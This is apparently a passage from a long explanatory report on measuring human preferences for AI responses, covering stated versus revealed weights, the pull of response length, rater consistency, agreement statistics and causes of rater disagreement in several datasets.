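The second measure, a lens composite, combines twelve text features, including length and headings. The analysts weighted each feature by how well it predicted the ratings participants gave their favourite response on the attribute. The composite for factuality therefore estimates what makes a response seem factual to readers.

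The third measure uses no text, only the average rating that other participants gave each of the 21 models' responses on the attribute. The analysts call this an aggregate attribute profile. They calculated it from half of the participants and tested it on the other half, after removing the part of each person's ratings that their own priorities could predict.

When each measure was tested separately, the average γ was 0.08 for the text proxies, 0.42 for the lens composites and 0.93 for the profiles. The table reports a regression that includes all three measures at once. The table's third column shows how strongly each text proxy is associated with participants' own ratings of the attribute, where 1 would be a very strong association.

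| Attribute | Text proxy | Link between proxy and perceived attribute | γ for the text proxy | γ for the model's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Fluency | Absence of cut-off or repeated text | 0.09 | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Diversity | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Safety | Phrases such as "consult a" | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
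| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words | 0.01 | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| Creativity | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Values | Similarity to the person's self-description | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Average | | | 0.00 | 0.85 |

People who say factuality matters more to them therefore tend to give relatively higher ratings to models that other people find factual. The text proxies may not have shown this pattern because most of them barely corresponded to what readers perceived (third column).

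The seven profiles may all measure general quality. Their average correlation across models is 0.92, so if people find a model fluent, they nearly always find it helpful too. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu removed the part that the profiles share, the average γ fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly above zero. When they paired each priority with the profile of a different attribute, the average was −0.06. Some of the link between priorities and profiles must therefore be specific to the attribute.

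The link is limited, though. For values, the attribute on which participants' sliders varied most, γ was only 0.17, with a standard error of 0.29. A profile also belongs to a model, so it gives the same score to every response the model writes. Developers therefore can't use the profiles to predict which of a model's responses a person would prefer, which they need to know to train it.

### The weight on length

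Response length had the largest weight, but the survey did not include it. One standard deviation of length added 5.56 rating points. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and wording typical of refusals subtracted 2.14. The seven text proxies together raised the share of rating variation that the regression explained from 19.5% to 22.6%. The five features that the survey left out raised it to 23.1% on their own.

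This is surprising because Kirk and colleagues had told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. The median answer had 57 words. Length still had a smaller effect, 1.84 points, in later turns, when participants compared two answers from the same model.

Length probably matters partly because readers treat it as a sign of other qualities. Participants rated longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. A person who puts factuality first on the sliders and then rewards longer answers may therefore believe she is being consistent. She may want accurate answers but be poor at recognising them, so it would be a mistake to treat her ratings as her true preferences and her survey answers as confused.

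Some participants raised length themselves in the comments they could write after each conversation. The analysts searched these comments with a set of rules, which found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. About three-quarters of the flagged requests were real, but the rules missed roughly four out of five of the requests that an independent reader found.

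Participants' requests for shorter or longer answers were a rough signal, but they predicted the weight on length better than the sliders did. For each participant, the analysts took the share of her other conversations in which she asked for shorter answers and subtracted the share in which she asked for longer ones. A participant who asked for shorter answers in a quarter of her other conversations, and never for longer ones, gave length about 1.5 points less weight. When the analysts counted only earlier conversations, the association was a little over half as large. Participants' relative priorities on the seven sliders added no detectable information about their weight on length.

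These people also don't seem to have disliked length. Subtracting 1.5 from the average weight leaves about 4 points, so our participant would still rate longer answers higher, just by less. Her requests may have been about particular answers that rambled. Requests for shorter answers also weren't associated with the weight on length in the same conversation, which is odd if the requests express a settled taste. Perhaps people ask for shorter answers when every answer on the screen is too long, and the differences between the answers then tell us little.

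Participants also explained their choices by rating statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". These ratings were closely related to their ratings of the response on the same attribute (standardized association 0.55), but almost unrelated to the text features (0.03 for the matching proxy and 0.05 for length). Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this, but it is weak support for them because participants gave both sets of ratings on the same occasion and in nearly the same words. The two sets would probably agree in any case.

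### Personal weights from six conversations

The weight on length also depended on the conversation. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in open-ended ones, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. People penalized refusal wording less in controversial conversations, perhaps because they expected some caution there.

To see whether people have stable weights underneath this variation, Chen, Zheng and Zhu separated differences between people from differences between one person's conversations. After they rescaled each person's ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23. The standard deviation between people was 0.17, so a person one standard deviation below average gave length a weight of 0.06, and a person one standard deviation above gave it 0.40. But the standard deviation between conversations was also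 0.17, so one person's weight on length varied about as much between conversations as average weights varied between people.

About six conversations per person were far too few to estimate such weights. When the analysts estimated each participant's weights separately from two halves of her conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. This doesn't show that people lack stable weights, because the analysts also found correlations of at most 0.04 when they simulated the same number of conversations for participants whose weights differed by the estimated amounts. The evidence for stable differences comes from a statistical model fitted to all participants at once. A method with fewer assumptions gave a wide range for how much people differ in the weight they give length, and that range included zero.

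The reasons people gave for their choices were much more repeatable, with correlations between halves of 0.55 to 0.76, though repeatable answers can still be wrong.

For a developer, the practical test is how well the weights predict people's ratings. A pooled model, which uses the same weights for everyone, ranked 65.8% of pairs of unseen responses in the same order as the participant's ratings. The analysts then added different kinds of information and measured the change in accuracy.

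| Information added to the pooled model | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Sliders, combined with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Sliders, combined with model profiles | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
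| The person's liking for particular models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Requests about length and comments on formatting | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Replacing the linear pooled model with a more flexible one that used no personal information gained over eight times as much. The link between sliders and profiles was the best evidence that stated weights mean something, but it barely improved predictions of which response a person would rate higher.

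Weights fitted to a person's other conversations slightly reduced the error in predicting ratings, but not the error in predicting the order of the responses, which is usually what matters for training.

### Why the two might disagree

Chen, Zheng and Zhu consider four explanations for the weak match, which can all be true at once. People may lack insight into their own judgements. The measures may not match what people mean by the attribute names. The profiles may do better only because they average many raters, which removes noise. And the weights may depend on the request, so no single number can represent them.

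They find a mismatch of measures plausible, since the average γ rose as the measures got closer to readers' perceptions. But only the gap between the text proxies and the profiles was statistically clear, and the lens composites predicted the perceptions of new participants poorly. The profiles are also much less noisy than any measurement of a single response. The PRISM data can't separate these possibilities.

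In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent received a person's choices and another received that person's instructions. The agent given the choices correctly predicted 74% of the person's later choices, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71%. Both would have got some right without any information about the person, since a few pairs had an obviously better option.

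With lotteries, people's own descriptions did almost as well as their choices, whereas the PRISM sliders gave no detectable gain. Everybody measures a lottery's attributes in the same way, and participants could see the average payment and the variability on the screen while they chose and wrote. This fits the idea that mismatched measures cause much of the trouble with AI responses, though writing free text and having just seen their own choices may also have helped participants. Much of the remaining gap came from poor writing, since instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices. When asked to pick one of the two agents, participants chose the one that suited them better no more often than chance.

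Creative writing is at the other extreme, because readers have no agreed measure of a good paragraph. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, asked 60 readers about their habits and tastes, including how much they cared about qualities such as an original style or a surprising plot. Each reader then chose between short passages in 100 pairs. The survey answers had limited value for predicting these choices. A model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted 75.8% of that reader's other choices, compared with 67.7% for a model of the majority's choices.

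That looks far more encouraging for personal weights than the gain of 0.13 points in PRISM, surely in part because each reader supplied 100 choices. But the 75.8% is probably too high. Each test used ten pairs, and Chung and colleagues tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and reported the best result. If ten people each guessed ten pairs by tossing coins, the best score would average about 74%. Successive versions of one model are much more alike than that, so the real inflation is smaller. Still, the model of the majority's choices was tested on about 200 pairs each time, so luck could raise its score much less. The models that used survey answers had larger tests too, so the comparison may also understate the value of the survey.

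Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, had already found only weak correlations between the sliders and the attribute ratings people gave after each conversation. They suggested that the conversation, the model or the design of the task might be responsible. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's analysis narrows down the possible causes, but it is a working paper on a single dataset of short answers from late-2023 models, and current models write longer and better ones. Nobody independently checked whether the text proxies measure factuality or safety. The analysts also added the comparison of the three measures after writing their plan, so it needs a fresh test.

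### Wording the question

The most direct lesson is that questions should be about things people can see. Nearly everyone gives a high rating when asked "How important are factual and informative responses?", but those ratings don't show what length people prefer. Asking "Would you rather have this answer in 50 words or 150?" makes people choose between brevity and detail. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call direct questions about length promising but haven't tested them. Their evidence comes from people who brought up length unprompted, who may care about it more than the average user.

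The timing of the question probably matters too. Chung and colleagues put their survey before the reading task so that the passages wouldn't influence the survey responses. A developer who wants to predict choices would want to ask afterwards, because someone who has just read four answers knows what "too long" looks like. The question should also specify the kind of request it covers, since the same person may want a longer answer about a political dispute than about a recipe.

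Attributes that readers can't judge just by reading a response need different treatment. If a person values factual answers but rewards long ones because they seem more factual, a question about length will predict her ratings better than a question about facts. Training on her judgments would build that mistake into the model. Her judgment can be enough for length, because she is the one who has to read the response. For factuality, the developer would do better to ask her only how much weight it should get and have someone else check the facts.

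## How consistent the answers are

Asking a rater how long she likes responses to be is useful only if she would say the same next week. Consistency is how often one rater gives the same answer when asked again, and agreement is how often different raters give the same answer. A developer can measure agreement by having two raters judge the same responses once each. Consistency is harder to measure because the same rater has to judge the same responses again, preferably after forgetting her first judgments.

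### Why consistency limits agreement

Suppose a rater picks response A over response B with probability p each time she sees the pair, and another rater does so with probability q. If each answer is independent of the others, the first rater repeats herself with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the two raters match each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A little algebra connects these quantities:

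$$\text{agreement} = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2} - (p - q)^2$$

Here c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that the first and second rater, respectively, give the same answer when asked the same question again. Agreement between the raters can't exceed their average consistency, and only the last term reflects a difference between them.

Two raters who each pick A 80% of the time have identical preferences, but each repeats her own choice only 68% of the time, so they also agree with each other only 68% of the time. If one picks A 90% of the time and the other 60%, they repeat their own choices 82% and 52% of the time, an average of 67%, and agree with each other 58% of the time. Their different preferences account for 9 points of the 42% disagreement, and their inconsistency accounts for the other 33.

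A similar limit applies to scores. If each rater's scores correlate at 0.6 with the scores they give on a second occasion, and their errors are random, two raters' scores can't be expected to correlate above 0.6. In one case, two people judged the same plans for undoing an AI agent's damage and picked the same one only slightly more often than chance. Because neither was asked twice, it was impossible to tell whether they wanted different things or were each inconsistent.

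### Statistics that allow for chance

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer.

Suppose two raters say whether safety or helpfulness matters more for each of 100 prompts. They both choose safety for 80 prompts and helpfulness for 5, so they agree on 85. If the 15 disagreements split 8 to 7, one rater chooses safety 88 times and the other 87. Chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) = 0.31. If each rater had chosen safety for about half the prompts and they still agreed on 85, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70.

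The 85% agreement and the kappa of 0.31 describe the same answers. Kappa is low because the two raters both named helpfulness for only 5 of the 20 prompts where at least one of them did. A developer who wants to know when to put helpfulness first would learn little from these raters, but one who plans to use a single weight everywhere might be satisfied with 85% agreement.

An extreme case comes from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how models use remembered preferences. Two raters checked whether 200 pairs of situations were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs and kappa was 0.

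Ordinary kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 0 against a 4. Quadratically weighted kappa fixes this by squaring the distance between the scores:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O_ij is the share of items that the first rater scored i and the second scored j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. A one-point gap counts as 1, and a four-point gap counts as 16.

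Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − D_o/D_e, also compares observed disagreement with chance disagreement, but it handles any number of raters and missing scores. D_o is the average disagreement between scores of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the dataset, whoever gave them. As a result, a consistent difference in strictness between raters lowers alpha sharply. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, quadratically weighted kappa is 0, but alpha is about −1.

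The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves. In the version for a single rater, called ICC(2,1), it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where the three terms are the variance between responses, the variance between strict and lenient raters, and everything else. Averaging the scores of k raters divides the last two terms by k, so the ICC of the average rises with k. ICC falls when the responses are all about equally good, even if the raters make no more mistakes than before.

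These statistics can make the same data look quite different. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), raters from five Arab regions judged the cultural appropriateness of model responses on a five-point scale. Their ratings were within one point of each other 74.1% of the time, but the ICC was 0.58 and the quadratically weighted kappa was 0.54. The ICC and kappa are close because both allow for chance, penalize large gaps more and count differences in raters' strictness as disagreement.

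### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether trained experts with a shared rubric agree better than crowd workers, using three certified psychiatrists. The team wrote prompts about mental health, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it, and collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute practice session with the scales, the psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

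The table shows the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of all three, and alpha. The last column, calculated from the first, shows how many raters are needed for their average to reach an ICC of 0.75. A common guideline calls an ICC of 0.75 excellent and anything below 0.40 poor.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
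| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 12 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 9 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 8 |

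These values are far below the kappas of up to 0.79 in HelpSteer2, but its developers calculated those after discarding ratings that disagreed, while Jafari and colleagues kept all the ratings.

The boundaries factor covers whether a response makes its limits clear. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 92% of responses a 2 and averaged 2.13. In an interview, Rater C explained that they gave high marks only when the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A, who averaged 3.82, was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

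A consistent difference in strictness between raters is enough to make alpha negative. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. They point out that Rater C scored 2 on 96% of the responses that Rater A scored 4. But Rater C scored 2 on 92% of all responses, so the 96% is close to what would happen if the two raters' scores were unrelated.

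A steady gap cancels out when the developer compares two responses that the same person scored, so it does no harm to weights fitted to differences between responses. Rater C's scores hardly ever differ, so a developer who used them could not learn which responses set better boundaries.

The disagreement was also larger for some kinds of risk. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It was 0.598 for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for responses that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. They describe suicide and self-harm as the worst categories, though in their table the figure for responses that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The differences between categories are modest, since scores of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44 and scores of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67.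 The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but those are almost the two extremes of ten categories, and a gap between extremes is more likely to be significant by chance.

The harm scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes the scale in two conflicting ways. It says that 5 is the best score on every factor, but later says that higher harm scores mean more harm. Rater C's average for severity was 4.73, which would mean Rater C thought the responses were very safe under the first description and very dangerous under the second. The first seems more likely for responses from mainstream models. If so, most of the harm scores were bunched near the top of the scale, which would lower the ICC even if the psychiatrists seldom differed by much.

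Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from the psychiatrists' own inconsistency. The strictness gap on boundaries is too steady to be explained that way, but inconsistency could account for some of the disagreement on factors such as correctness.

### When raters agree on the attributes

Agreement can be much higher when the question is easier. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies language models acting as judges, but it also had seven people compare 23 pairs of responses. For each pair, they said which response was better overall and which had more of each of two or three attributes, such as conciseness or humour, for a total of 55 attribute questions. Pairwise agreement between people was 92.3% on the attribute questions and 62.1% on the overall choices.

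In one case, the user says that a thief took all his lamps and asks how he felt. One response makes a pun on "delighted", and the other offers sympathy and advises him to call the police. All seven people found the pun funnier and the other more empathetic, but four preferred the sympathetic response, two preferred the pun and one did not choose.

The people and the psychiatrists did different tasks, and it is easier to see which of two answers is shorter than to decide whether one answer deserves a 3 or a 4 for empathy. Cao and colleagues also chose 21 of the 23 pairs because language models disagreed about which response was better, so low overall agreement was likely. When calculating agreement on an attribute, they left out people who saw no clear difference. In one case, four people said that the same response used more examples, three did not choose, and the agreement counted as 100%.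 The 92.3% figure is therefore probably higher than a developer would get from ordinary prompts and a fixed list of attributes.

The language models agreed less on attributes that required knowledge to judge. When two models preferred different responses overall, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. People might well show the same pattern, but 55 questions are too few to tell.

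### Scoring the same response twice

The simplest test of consistency is to have people score the same thing again. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts re-scored some proposals after about three months. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same and the rest moved by one point, more often up than down. All the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight scores.

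Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs in which one person had rated responses to nearly identical prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale in 136 of these pairs (20%). The team also reports that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of that person's pairs. These figures give very different impressions of a typical rater, though both could be correct if a few people supplied many consistent pairs.

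In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One person typed "Hello", got the same friendly greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved content like this, on which nobody would have a real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people made up on the spot. For example, one person gave a score of 87 once and 54 another time to the same neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model.

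The team selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so they show how far scores can move but not how often. PRISM participants also scored answers side by side, and the same greeting might deserve a higher score next to three bad answers than next to three good ones. A person could therefore score it differently without having changed their standards.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent but differently worded, and compared the scores each person gave the two versions. In 71% of cases the scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control systems and 0 to a request for much the same thing in more technical language. That person may have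 misread the technical version rather than lacked a stable view about sabotage.

Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the data more lenient. But the difference may also arise because people who score nearly every prompt close to 100 are unlikely to contradict themselves. Removing inconsistent raters would then favour people who use only the top of the scale, which doesn't make their judgements more reliable.

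### Making the same choice twice

Choices avoid the problem of shifting scales, but people also change their choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of stored responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They were much less consistent when they had called a response "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better", and the team tested its models only on the clear preferences. This makes testing easier, but it leaves out the close calls, which are the ones that show how a rater trades one attribute against another.

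The best evidence comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a study of kidney allocation rather than language models. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six came up twice in every session, with the order of features and patients shuffled. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

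On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, found 10% to 18% for controversial cases. These figures understate the inconsistency, because the usual answer is whichever one the person gave most often. Even someone answering by coin toss would depart from it only about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten repeats. A person who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will match her earlier answer on about two repeats in three.

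People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They were less consistent when the features split evenly, when people used more features, and when they took longer to decide. This makes weights harder to estimate, because the comparisons that force a trade-off, and so are most informative about a person's weights, are the ones that person is most likely to answer differently next time.

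People can also contradict themselves within minutes if the answer format changes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants about 22 months after the original study, mainly to compare models. Participants talked with four models side by side, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

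Kirk and colleagues call this human self-consistency and use it as a ceiling on how well a simulated user could predict a person's rankings. It compares a person's answers in two formats from one sitting, with the same conversations still on the screen, so it doesn't measure consistency over time. People would probably match their earlier rankings less often after a few weeks.

### Comparing whole sets of weights

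Agreement between two preference vectors can be measured in several ways. One is to compare the weights attribute by attribute, using the average difference or, when many people are asked twice, an intraclass correlation (ICC) for each attribute. Another is to compare only the order of the attributes, usually with Kendall's tau, which is the share of attribute pairs that the two vectors put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. A third is to apply both vectors to the same pairs of responses and count how often the preferred response differs.

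The table compares three pairs of vectors on each measure. The last column assumes that the differences between responses on each attribute are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread.

| One vector | Another vector | Average difference per attribute | Kendall's tau | Pairs with different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.29 | 1 | 23% |
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.36 | 0.03 | −1 | 4% |
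| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0, because of the tie | 6% |

The vectors in the first row rank the attributes in the same order but produce different winners on nearly a quarter of response pairs, while those in the second row rank them in opposite orders but almost always produce the same winner. The most useful measure for training is therefore how often the winners differ. This depends on the response pairs, since two attributes that rise and fall together rarely force a trade-off. Weights of 0.5 and 0.6 produce different winners on only 6% of the pairs here, but these include the pair from the first section, in which one answer was more helpful and the other more harmless.

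Keswani and colleagues used a version of this measure. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session, used the models to choose between 10,000 random pairs of patients, and calculated how often the same person's models from two sessions agreed, correcting for chance as kappa does. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). Sixty answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so two models would differ somewhat even if the person's weights stayed the same. But that error should be about the same after one day as after ten, so the decline suggests that some people's weights changed.

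People who answered the repeated comparisons consistently tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired. Either way, a developer would get more lopsided weights from their last session than from their first. Among the 153 people who were below the median on both kinds of stability, the importance of each feature kept shifting. When models trained on their answers predicted their other choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group with one method and 5 points higher with another.

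These are revealed weights. Keswani and colleagues also asked people to score and rank the features by importance, but only once, at the end of the last session, so we can't tell from the data whether stated weights are stable.

PRISM-X comes closer to having people state their priorities twice. In 2025 it showed participants the instructions for an AI that they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences, though daily use of language models in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. When invited to edit the text to reflect their current views, 47% changed something, and the edits were mostly small.

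This is encouraging, but agreeing with earlier words is easier than producing them again. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences, so people may accept a statement largely because somebody tells them it is theirs. The texts also don't say how much each attribute matters, so someone who still wants an AI to be honest and kind in 2025 may have changed her mind about which matters more.

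The most direct evidence on how consistently people state their weights comes from older work in decision analysis, where two sets of direct ratings from the same person picked the same option 88% of the time. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent for language models, though the test would be easy to run. A developer could ask the same raters the same importance questions a few weeks apart, apply both sets of weights to a few hundred real pairs of responses, and count how often they pick different winners. The developer could then make the same count for weights from two different raters. If a rater's two sets of weights disagree on winners about as often as her weights and another rater's do, there is no point in using separate weights for her.

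## What disagreement between raters can mean

Asking raters the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement comes from inconsistency. How a developer should handle the rest depends on its cause.

### Five sources of disagreement

Some disagreements come from mistakes, as when a rater clicks the wrong button or skims a response. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found a response that only repeated the user's prompt, which one person scored 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The 1 makes sense, and the person probably hadn't read the response carefully when they gave it 47.

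Raters may also disagree because a prompt is unclear. If a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program), one rater may expect a chatty description and another a command line. The question put to the raters can be unclear too. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Testing each rater for consistency won't reveal these differences, because each will answer the same way every time.

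Raters who understand the task the same way may still read a response differently. For example, one may notice a wrong medicine dose that another misses, or find the tone warm while another finds it patronising.

Raters can also agree on a response's attributes but weigh them differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Raters may all value accuracy, referral to a doctor and calming the user, but those who rank these differently will prefer different responses. Buyl and colleagues also found, in two public datasets, that raters often rank such values arbitrarily, so an unusual choice doesn't always reflect a considered ranking.

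Finally, raters may hold values that no attribute on the list captures. Suppose a user asks for a veal recipe, and a rater thinks nobody should eat veal. She may agree that the recipe is more helpful, more correct and shorter than a response suggesting mushrooms, and still prefer the mushroom response. No set of weights on those three attributes can explain her choice.

### Three raters and two responses

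Choices alone can't tell us whether raters disagree because they weigh the attributes differently or because they read the responses differently. In the table, three raters score two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order, and then choose between them.

| Rater | Weights | Scores for A | Scores for B | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
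| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | A |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 2.6 | 3.4 | B |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | B |

Raters 2 and 3 both pick B, so a developer who saw only the choices would group them together. But Rater 3 has the same weights as Rater 1. She thinks A is unhelpful and scores B higher on both attributes, so she would pick B whatever her weights were.

Suppose an analyst uses the same attribute scores for every rater, 4 and 2 for A and 2 and 4 for B, and infers weights from the choices. Rater 3 would appear to put more than half of her weight on harmlessness. A model personalised using that weight would be more cautious than she wants.

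The developer should check A's facts. If Rater 3 has spotted a real error and the others accept her scores, all three pick B. If she is mistaken and accepts their scores, she switches to A, and A becomes the majority choice. Raters 1 and 2 would still disagree, and no further fact about the responses would settle it.

A fourth rater might have the same scores and weights as Rater 1 and still pick B. If she picks A when asked again, her first answer was a slip. If she keeps picking B, the list of attributes probably lacks something she cares about.

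Real attribute scores are harder to interpret. Rater 3's low score for A is evidence that she read the response differently, but the halo effect could also explain it.

### Causes of disagreement in two datasets

Researchers seldom have this much information, so they usually have to infer the causes from the responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences*, using all the ratings, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out of HelpSteer2. They looked for pairs where raters preferred different responses, and left out those where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point gap between a rater's overall scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one.

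By this definition, preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Slips alone could produce similar figures, so we can't infer much about causes from them. Suppose four raters all prefer the same response, but each picks the other one by mistake 10% of the time. At least one will dissent on 34% of pairs, or 27% if there are three raters. The comparison is rough because it ignores ties and strength of preference. Slips are a less plausible explanation when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Such pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

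Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of causes for the disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. The percentages in the table sum to about 160 because the disagreement over a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | Two ways of pretending to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
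| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
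| Model's abilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Offering a method for finding primes as the answer to a different problem | 14% | 24% |

The causes of disagreement depend heavily on the prompts. Disagreements about safety and about kinds of refusal are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, which comes mostly from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The samples are also small, so a share of 24% among 100 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 33%.

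The researchers agreed moderately well on why raters disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which counted a match only when two researchers listed exactly the same causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62. That is respectable for ten categories that can overlap, but the researchers still differed often enough that their labels give only a rough idea of how common each cause is.

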